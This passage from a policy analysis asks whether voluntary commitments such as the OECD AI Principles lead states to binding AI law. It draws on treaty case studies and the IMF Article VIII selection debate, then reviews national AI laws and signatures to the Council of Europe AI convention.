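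The Rotterdam Convention is a clearer test than the bribery case of whether voluntary participants go on to ratify. During the interim period, more than 170 countries appointed a national authority to run the voluntary procedure. The treaty needed only 50 ratifications to take effect, but getting them took more than five years, so most participants had not ratified by then. The treaty came into force in February 2004, and the voluntary procedure ended two years later, according to the convention's website.

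The treaty has since gained more than 160 parties, so most countries that took part in the voluntary procedure eventually accepted the binding one. The United States signed in 1998 but has never ratified. Because nearly every country took part in the voluntary procedure, participation was a poor predictor of which would ratify first. It is also hard to know what difference the voluntary stage made, because there were almost no non-participants to compare with.

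### Forests

The Rio summit called for a treaty on chemicals but failed to agree on one for forests. The G7 and other industrialised countries wanted a binding agreement. Malaysia, India and many other developing countries refused because they saw it as a threat to their control over their natural resources. They also objected that rich countries had cleared much of their own forest and were offering little money in return. The governments settled for the Forest Principles, which they explicitly described as non-legally binding.

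Between 1995 and 2000, two successive UN bodies produced about 270 proposals for action but no agreement to negotiate a forest treaty. Canada and the EU still wanted a treaty, and Malaysia had come to support one, but the United States had turned against the idea, and Brazil opposed it too. Many environmental groups also opposed a treaty by then, because they feared that a weak one would make destructive logging look legitimate.

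In 2007, the UN General Assembly adopted another non-binding forest instrument. European governments later tried to negotiate a binding agreement of their own, but those talks also failed.

During the voluntary stage, governments developed common ways to describe sustainable forestry and to report on the state of their forests. But better reporting could not resolve their main disagreements, which were about money and sovereignty. All the governments at Rio adopted the principles together, so there were no early joiners to compare with later ones.

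The United States in 2008 and the EU in 2010 did pass binding laws on a narrower subject, the trade in illegally harvested timber. An importer can break such a law with a single shipment, whereas it is much harder to tell when a country has broken a promise to manage all its forests sustainably. The laws show that a field can get binding rules after its treaty talks fail, but they are not good evidence that the Forest Principles helped, because both governments were already concerned about illegal logging.

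### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

None of these cases shows what a government would have done if it had stayed out. The best-known attempt to find out concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports and interest. The duty is binding and permanent once accepted, but each country can choose when to accept it, and about half took more than 30 years.

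Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the IMF's Article VIII duty not to restrict payments changes a government's conduct because breaking it would damage the government's credibility with investors. She used yearly data on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997 and controlled for economic conditions such as growth and swings in trade prices. Countries that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than those that had not.

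Simmons also found that countries were more likely to accept the duty if others in their region had. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a region's countries that had accepted, the rate of acceptance among the others rose by 31%. Countries that were using IMF loans were less likely to accept, which suggests that the IMF was not using its loans to pressure them into accepting.

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) raised the main objection, that much of the change in countries' behavior came before they accepted the duty not to restrict payments. In the same data, countries that had accepted the duty restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. But among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before acceptance. The IMF usually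 encouraged a country to accept only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so the countries that accepted were already doing what the rule required.

Simmons had controlled for differences that appear in economic statistics. Von Stein was concerned about differences that do not, such as a government's political will to keep its economy open. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

- A country's tendency to accept the duty = *wγ* + *μ*
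- Its tendency to restrict payments = *α* + *xβ* + *ε*

Here *w* and *x* are things researchers can measure, *γ* and *β* are their effects, and *α* is a baseline that may differ between countries that have accepted and those that have not. *μ* and *ε* contain everything unmeasured. An ordinary regression gives a reliable estimate of the duty's effect only if *μ* and *ε* are unrelated. If political will makes a government both more likely to accept and less likely to restrict payments, *μ* and *ε* are negatively related, and the estimate of the duty's effect includes the effect of political will.

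Von Stein estimated separate equations for restrictions in the two groups of countries and allowed for this relationship in each. Among countries that had accepted the duty, the correlation was −0.53, as predicted. The duty's estimated effect was only 13 percentage points in the first year after a country removed its restrictions, and almost nothing from the second year on. By this estimate, selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the ordinary method.

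Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract governments already willing to comply and constrain them afterwards. A government may sincerely want to keep payments open but still be tempted to restrict them in a crisis, when it would have to weigh the damage to its reputation. It may also remove restrictions early because it plans to accept the duty, in which case the treaty caused some of the change that came before acceptance.

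They also found that one variable in von Stein's model equalled 1 only for countries that had already accepted the duty. It therefore predicted acceptance almost perfectly, and the model could not produce reliable estimates. When they ran the model assuming no hidden selection, the estimated effect in the second year rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore came from other choices, such as how each handled time.

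For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins paired countries that accepted with similar ones that did not. They started with 66 countries that accepted and 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not, and found good matches for 42 to 47 of the 66. The countries in each pair had nearly the same history of restrictions and were similar on measures meant to capture political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after acceptance, those that had accepted were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

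Matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. In *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the data with a method that allows for such differences and makes weaker assumptions than von Stein's about their distribution. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Accepting Article VIII made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely in the countries that accepted, and the effect lasted about a decade. The effect would have been 10.5 points in the countries that did not accept, which would have had to change more, and this difference is evidence of selection.

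| | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison of the two groups | 50 points |
| Simmons | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 points in the year after acceptance |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 5.9 points for countries that accepted; 10.5 for those that did not |

The estimates measure slightly different things, but all are far below the 50-point gap in the raw data. The estimate by Braumoeller and colleagues is probably the most credible because it addresses the main weakness of each earlier method, though it too depends on a statistical model of unobserved factors.

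Comparisons between Adherents to the OECD's AI Principles and other countries are likely to have the same problem. Adherence also creates no legal duty, so there is less reason to expect an effect.

Von Stein's account suggests, however, that careful admission can be useful. The IMF usually waited until a country had removed its restrictions, so acceptance was a good sign of how that country would behave. The OECD doesn't check an applicant's AI policies before letting it adhere, so adherence cannot work as a sign in the same way.

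### Does compliance show that a rule worked?

Even perfect compliance may mean little if a rule is easy to follow, as George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). States readily comply with shallow agreements, even without enforcement, but deep agreements give them more reason to cheat and so usually need stronger enforcement.

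In environmental policy, governments often set commitments first and leave enforcement for later. Victor's *Enforcing International Law* warns against this approach and argues that the evidence in its favour is misleading. Nearly all Adherents to the AI Principles have a national AI strategy or are writing one, but it would be a similar mistake to conclude from this that a stricter text could also do without enforcement.

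Human rights treaties are a harder test because many governments that ratify them would have to change a lot to comply. Oona Hathaway compared the human rights records of 166 countries in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was often associated with no improvement, and sometimes with worse practices than expected, though full democracies did somewhat better. One explanation is that a government earns praise for ratifying and then faces less pressure to change.

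In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons concluded more hopefully that treaties improved some practices, mainly in countries that were neither stable democracies nor entrenched autocracies. People there still had rights to win and some freedom to demand them, and they could use the treaty in court, in parliament or in protests. Citizens of stable democracies had less need of it, while harsh autocracies left people little chance to use it.

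If adherence to the AI Principles worked in the same way, its effects should be easier to find in Brazil or Peru than in Saudi Arabia. The effects would probably be small even in Brazil and Peru, because a human rights treaty can give people a claim to take to court, while the AI Principles are only a text they can quote.

Most of this research concerns treaties, and many of the studies of non-binding instruments are case studies without a comparison group. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, includes cases in which non-binding promises were more ambitious than treaties. In 1987, for example, North Sea governments promised to cut their discharges of certain pollutants by about half by 1995. Unlike the AI Principles, this promise set a numerical target and a deadline.

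The best-known study of a voluntary programme for companies is less encouraging. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environment programme, reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. They blamed the lack of penalties, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required. The Seoul commitments also lack penalties, although journalists and watchdog groups follow AI developers much more closely than they followed chemical companies.

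### Which conditions do AI principles meet?

Three cases cannot prove which conditions a voluntary text needs to become law, especially when we already know their outcomes. But the bribery and chemicals cases shared several features that the forest case lacked.

| | Bribery | Chemicals | Forests | OECD AI Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for equal binding rules | Strong, led by the United States | Broad, among importers and exporters | Divided, with governments changing sides | Divided |
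| Reporting during the voluntary stage | Regular reviews by a working group | Import decisions on each listed chemical | Voluntary national reports | A policy survey and occasional overall reports |
| Main duty in the later treaty | Make foreign bribery a crime | Respect an importing country's decision | No treaty | Not applicable |
| Time from voluntary text to treaty | Three and a half years | Nine years | No treaty after 34 years | Not applicable |

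**A powerful state that wants equal rules.** On AI, the EU comes closest to the role the United States played in anti-bribery rules, because it already has a strict law. But the AI Act also covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, so the EU can hold competitors to the same rules in its own market without a treaty. American exporters in the 1990s were losing contracts in other countries, where US law could not reach most of their rivals. The EU would have a similar motive only if its companies lost business abroad because of its AI rules. The US government is trying to limit the AI laws of its own states.

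The OECD regularly surveys AI policies, but it doesn't assess whether each Adherent has kept its promises. The bribery working group could ask every member the same simple question, whether bribing a foreign official was a crime in its country. A similar group for AI could ask which regulator is responsible for AI and what it has done. The Hiroshima Reporting Framework is closer to a working reporting system because participating companies report every year, but nobody routinely checks their answers.

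In the older cases, the voluntary commitments that became binding tended to be narrow duties that outsiders could observe. The OECD's AI Principles most closely resemble the Forest Principles, because both cover an entire field in general terms. The Seoul commitments fit the pattern better, since the state laws in California and New York included the narrow duty to publish a safety framework but not the vaguer promise to withhold a dangerous model.

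The comparison with chemicals fails on inspection, because a customs officer can often establish what is in a shipment, but outsiders can't easily tell what a developer found when it tested a model, or whether it used a more dangerous one internally. AI also changes much faster than the list of hazardous pesticides. The Rotterdam Convention offers a partial solution to this, because it lists the chemicals it covers in an annex that the parties can extend without negotiating a new treaty. Governments could do the same with a list of dangerous AI capabilities.

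In the 1990s, each exporting country feared that banning bribes would hurt its own companies if other countries did not follow. Many governments now have the same fear about AI rules. The negotiators of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention addressed it by requiring large exporters to ratify the treaty before it took effect. An AI treaty could have a similar rule and take effect only once the countries with most of the leading developers had ratified it. But exports were spread among many countries, so no single one could block the Convention. Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so either country could probably stop such an AI treaty from taking effect.

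## Whether adherents have accepted binding AI rules

Nine countries outside the OECD adhere to its AI Principles. Three of them have a law made specifically for AI that applies across many sectors. Malta and Romania got theirs from the European Union, and Peru passed its own. No treaty devoted to AI binds any of the nine yet, because the Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force.

### What the convention requires

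The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* puts its duties on governments. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including measures on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. People whose rights could be significantly affected by an AI system must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and complain to an authority. Governments must also assess and reduce the risks of AI, and consider whether to ban some uses.

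These duties are much firmer than anything in the OECD Recommendation, but the phrase "adopt or maintain" lets a state rely on laws it already has. A country with working courts and good laws on privacy and discrimination might have to change little. Some articles require even less. For example, parties take measures on the reliability of AI systems only "as appropriate".

Each party to the convention must give an independent body the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that. The OECD has never required such reports from an individual Adherent. But the convention sets no penalties and has no court of its own, so parties settle disputes by negotiation. A party can also leave with about three months' notice.

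The convention has three exemptions:

- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the first of these a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because the exemption has conditions. But a government would not have to report on the activities it exempts, so other parties would have trouble checking whether it met those conditions.

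The rules for companies are looser than those for governments. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can do so either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. Opinio Juris warns that unclear obligations could undermine legal certainty, especially because companies develop and deploy so much AI.

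Three signatories have made this declaration so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The EU will do the same through its existing AI Act, as planned in the European Commission's proposal to join, which EU Monitor reproduced. Ukraine, the only non-member Adherent to the OECD principles among the three, chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. Ratification could therefore leave Ukrainian companies with few new duties.

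### How a state outside Europe can join

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to draft the convention and can sign it now. Seven are in the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four are Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Any other outside state needs an invitation, which it can receive only after the convention enters into force. A January 2025 note by the Council of Europe's Treaty Office on joining the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains the procedure:

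1. The government normally writes to the Council of Europe's Secretary General to ask for an invitation.
2. The organisation's staff consult all its member states and any other parties to the convention.
3. A working group examines the request, followed by the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. All the parties to the convention must agree.
4. The state has five years to use the invitation. Once it joins, it must help pay for monitoring.

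Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Singapore would all need an invitation to join the convention, so their absence from it is not evidence that they would refuse a binding commitment. Joining would also be much harder than adhering to the OECD principles, at least for Saudi Arabia, because any party worried about the kingdom's human rights record could block its invitation.

The convention enters into force at least three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. If those came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

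### Who has signed

*What Does AI Success Look Like* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) counted 18 countries and the EU as signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and described the convention as non-binding as of March 2026. North Macedonia signed in May and Albania in June, bringing the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database still showed only the EU's ratification.

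In September, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted a draft resolution urging governments to ratify the convention so that it can enter into force quickly. The resolution also encourages states elsewhere to ask to join (Karamanli, 2026, *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*).

None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. Outside the EU, 30 states are eligible to sign now, and 20 have done so.

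| States outside the EU | Eligible to sign now | Have signed |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Non-member Adherents to the OECD principles | 3 | 1 (33%) |
| States that have not adhered | 15 | 11 (73%) |

Of the three Adherents, Ukraine has signed and Argentina and Peru have not. If adherence made a state more likely to accept a treaty, the Adherents should have signed at a higher rate than the states that never adhered. But with only three Adherents, chance would produce a result at least this poor about a quarter of the time, even if adherence had no connection with signing.

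Council of Europe membership explains the pattern better. Eleven of its 14 members outside both the EU and the OECD have signed. Of the four drafting states outside all three organisations (Argentina, the Holy See, Peru and Uruguay), only Uruguay has signed.

The claim that adherence leads to treaties fits Latin America particularly poorly. Five Latin American states helped draft the convention. Four of them, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru, have accepted the OECD principles as members or non-members, but none of the four has signed the convention. The fifth, Uruguay, signed it in September 2025, although it has not adhered to the principles.

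Some states that have not adhered to the OECD principles are also showing interest in binding rules. According to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council of Europe's AI committee in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature. No African state took part in drafting the convention, so Egypt's adherence to the OECD principles in 2021 did not give it a place in the drafting.

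### What the non-member Adherents have done

The table covers the nine countries and the EU. The last column gives the most likely reason for what each has or hasn't done about binding rules.

| Adherent | Adhered | AI convention | General AI law | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | May 2019 | Could sign but has not | None known | The current government favours deregulation |
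| Brazil | May 2019 | Needs an invitation | Bill passed the Senate in December 2024 | Long domestic debate, with the EU as a model |
| Peru | May 2019 | Could sign but has not | Law of July 2023 and regulation of September 2025 | Initiative in Congress that borrowed OECD wording |
| Romania | May 2019 | Covered by the EU's ratification | EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | EU membership |
| Malta | By July 2021 | Covered by the EU's ratification | EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | EU membership |
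| Egypt | 2021 | Needs an invitation | None known | Focus on strategy and investment |
| Singapore | By July 2021 | Needs an invitation | None, but a narrow law on election deepfakes from October 2024 | Preference for voluntary frameworks |
| Ukraine | By July 2021 | Signed in May 2025 | None known | Council of Europe membership and EU candidacy |
| European Union | May 2024 | Signed in September 2024, ratified in May 2026 | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 |
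| Saudi Arabia | June 2025 | Needs an invitation | None known | Only 18 months since it adhered |

The EU is the only non-member Adherent to have ratified the convention, but the order of events rules out adherence as the cause. The Commission proposed the AI Act three years before the EU adhered, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before adherence. When the EU later ratified the convention, it said it would use the Act to meet its obligations concerning companies. This resembles the IMF cases in which governments accepted a duty after already doing what it required.

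Malta and Romania had no separate decision to make. As Golpayegani and colleagues explain, an EU regulation binds governments and companies in every member state without any further national law. The convention will also bind Malta and Romania without a separate decision, because a treaty concluded by the EU binds its member states under EU law.

Ukraine signed the convention more than three years after adhering to the AI principles. It has been in the Council of Europe since 1995 and a candidate for the EU since 2022, so it has strong reasons to follow European rules on AI. Albania, Moldova and eight other Council of Europe members outside the EU and the OECD signed without adhering, and Ukraine would probably have signed without adhering too.

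Peru is the best case for the claim that adherence leads to law. In July 2023, four years after adhering, it enacted Law 31814 to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. The law's definition of an AI-based system follows the OECD's 2019 wording almost exactly, including the "human-defined" objectives. It can't have come from the EU AI Act, which was still under negotiation and used different wording.

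Peru's 2023 law mostly stated principles and tasked the government with promoting AI. A regulation of September 2025 set stricter rules, banning some uses of AI and setting duties for high-risk ones. It began to apply in January 2026, with later deadlines for some sectors. So Peru went from a voluntary text to a weak law and then to a more demanding regulation, much as supporters of soft law would expect.

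The wording shows that the drafters used the OECD text, but they could have copied the published definition even if Peru had never adhered. Peru had also been in talks on OECD membership since 2022, which gave it a separate reason to follow OECD standards. Evidence from the congressional debates that legislators felt obliged by the 2019 adherence would make the case for its influence much stronger.

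**Narrow rules in Singapore and Brazil.** A country without a general AI law can still have binding rules on particular uses, which a count of general laws would miss. In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated election material. In October 2024, Singapore's parliament banned manipulated or AI-generated videos, images and audio that misrepresent election candidates. But the purpose of these rules is to protect elections from a specific threat, which both countries would have faced without the OECD principles.

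### Friends Group members and the case of Viet Nam

The October 2025 list of Friends Group countries from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes 20 outside the G7 and the OECD. Six of the 20 (30%) now have a general AI law, but five of those six are EU countries (Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania). Of the other 15, only Viet Nam (7%) has one.

| Friends Group members outside the G7 and OECD | Binding AI rules | Link to membership |
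|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, Romania | EU AI Act | None, since EU membership was enough |
| Viet Nam | AI law of December 2025 | Possible but doubtful |
| Peru | Law of 2023 and regulation of 2025 | The law came more than two years before Peru joined |
| India | Rules of February 2026 on labelling AI-generated content | No clear link |
| Kenya, Nigeria | Drafts in August 2026 | Too early to judge |

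Twelve states outside the OECD have signed the Council of Europe convention, and none was on the Friends Group's October 2025 list. Argentina and Serbia were the only group members outside the EU and the OECD that could have signed, and neither has. The lack of overlap is partly because Japan recruited heavily for the group in Southeast Asia, where no country had helped draft the convention. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the group prepares its members for the treaty.

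Viet Nam appears at first to be a clear success. It joined the Friends Group on 2 December 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and its National Assembly passed a law devoted to AI on 10 December 2025. The law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and places the strictest duties on the highest.

But work on binding rules had begun before Viet Nam joined. The government published a draft law on the digital technology industry that included provisions on AI in July 2024. The National Assembly was discussing the bill in November, the month before Viet Nam entered the group. It passed the bill in June 2025 and replaced the AI provisions with the separate AI law six months later.

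Domestic politics offers a stronger explanation. On 22 December 2024, the Politburo of Viet Nam's Communist Party adopted Resolution 57, which made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority and called for new laws to support them. In a one-party state, such a resolution gives ministries far more reason to act than membership of a voluntary group does.

The law's content does not suggest influence from the Hiroshima process either. Its risk levels resemble those in the EU AI Act, whereas the Hiroshima code lists actions for developers of advanced AI and leaves governments to decide how to regulate. It is unclear whether the drafters used the Hiroshima texts. If the ministry's papers for the National Assembly relied on them for particular articles, that would be good evidence that the group had influenced the content, though the decision to legislate would still have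 come earlier.

### States that legislated without adhering

China has had binding AI rules for longer than any non-member Adherent, although it has not adhered to the OECD principles and was not on the Friends Group's October 2025 list. It began regulating recommendation algorithms in March 2022, AI-generated media in January 2023, and generative AI services offered to the public in August 2023. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules partly serve political control of online information, which China had reason to pursue without the OECD's encouragement.

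Kazakhstan's president signed a general AI law on 17 November 2025. The country has not adhered to the OECD principles either, and it was not in the Friends Group at the end of October, though it has probably joined since. The lower house of parliament had already approved the bill in September, so the bill predates any membership in the group.

El Salvador is a useful comparison with Peru because both are Latin American countries that passed laws mainly promoting AI. El Salvador had not adhered to the principles when it passed its law in February 2025.

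The next table compares countries outside both the OECD and the EU. China's separate regulations count as a general AI law here because together they cover much of what a single law would. Narrow rules, such as Singapore's ban on election deepfakes, do not count. The last three groups overlap.

| Group | Countries | With a general AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Adherents to the OECD principles | 7 | 1 (14%): Peru |
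| G20 countries that have not adhered | 5 | 1 (20%): China |
| Friends Group members in October 2025 that have not adhered | 12 | 1 (8%): Viet Nam |
| All UN members that have not adhered | 143 | At least 4 (3%): China, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Viet Nam |

The Adherents have accepted binding AI rules at a higher rate than the 143 other UN members and a slightly lower rate than the G20 countries. Neither comparison is fair, because the 143 include many small or poor states with little AI industry and few officials to write a law, and the G20 countries are on average much larger than the Adherents. Matching each Adherent with a country of similar income, size and political system would be fairer, but seven Adherents are too few for that to work well.

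The numbers are also too small to show much, even if the groups were comparable. Only one of the seven Adherents has a general AI law, so a second would double their share. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from below 1% to 58%. The 150 countries in the first and last rows have at least five such laws between them. If those laws were distributed among the countries at random, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one Adherent had one.

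Adherence has not usually led to a general AI law within about five years. Of the six countries that had adhered by 2021, only Peru has one. These figures are consistent with adherence having a small effect on binding commitments, or none.

### How much of middle powers' AI policy is binding

Schwab and colleagues offer a broader picture. They examined AI governance in twenty "middle powers", by which they mean influential jurisdictions that do not host a developer at the frontier of AI. The EU is one of the twenty. They looked for provisions that apply to general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and coded four areas:

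- assessing severe risks
- evaluating and verifying models
- prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas by the end of July 2026, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance, national strategies and bills. The 22% is a share of provisions, not of countries, so a country with one statute and a long list of guidelines would lower it.

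The binding rules also contain little about the models themselves. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, so many are probably older or broader laws that happen to cover it. Four-fifths of the bodies in charge had their mandates before regulation of general-purpose AI began. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

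These results fit a modest version of the claim that adherence to voluntary principles leads to law. Voluntary texts have probably helped governments settle on the same topics and vocabulary, but most governments have not made the corresponding duties compulsory. Schwab and colleagues summarise this as agreement on form but not on legal force. They also found that definitions of general-purpose AI appear mostly in guidance and strategies, where precision matters least.

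A supporter could reply that voluntary commitments take time to become binding. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner, Hodes, who expects such commitments to turn gradually into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work like regulation. The mapping can't settle this because it covers only one date. If the same researchers repeated it in 2028 and found that the binding share had risen well above 22%, Hodes would have a stronger case.

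### Laws that were delayed or stalled

Binding rules can also be weakened or delayed. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to postpone most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies in Malta and Romania therefore have an extra 12 or 16 months to comply. The amendments also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent.

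The AI Act's first bans and its duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, but its high-risk rules were postponed. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues discuss, takes the repeated delays as a sign that the Act has faltered, and doubts that the EU will be able to enforce it against frontier developers. The postponement of the high-risk rules is better evidence that even a binding commitment depends on continued political support than that the Act has faltered. A voluntary text is even less protected against a loss of support, though it also has fewer duties that anyone would want to postpone.

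Brazil's AI legislation has stalled for much longer. The country's first major AI bill dates from February 2020, nine months after Brazil adhered to the OECD principles, and borrowed much of its vocabulary from them. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed it in September 2021. Critics thought the bill was too weak, and the Senate asked a commission of legal experts to write a stricter text, which became Bill 2338 of 2023.

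Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would ban some uses of AI, impose duties on high-risk ones and allow fines of up to 50 million reais or 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues described Brazil as still legislating.

The OECD's influence is visible in both Brazilian bills. The Senate's bill defines an AI system in nearly the same terms as the OECD's 2023 definition, but the EU AI Act uses those terms too, so the drafters could have taken them from either. The 2020 bill is better evidence of OECD influence because it came so soon after Brazil's adherence and before the EU had proposed its Act. Adherence may well have helped put AI legislation on Brazil's agenda. However, the 2020 bill, which was closer to the OECD principles, was also the weaker of the two, and the Senate set it aside.

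If Brazil's Chamber passes the stricter bill, two of the seven Adherents outside the EU will have a general AI law. Brazil would then be stronger evidence than Peru of some OECD influence, because its first bill came months after adherence and two years before membership talks began. But the law's important duties would have come mainly from the Senate's experts and the European model they studied.
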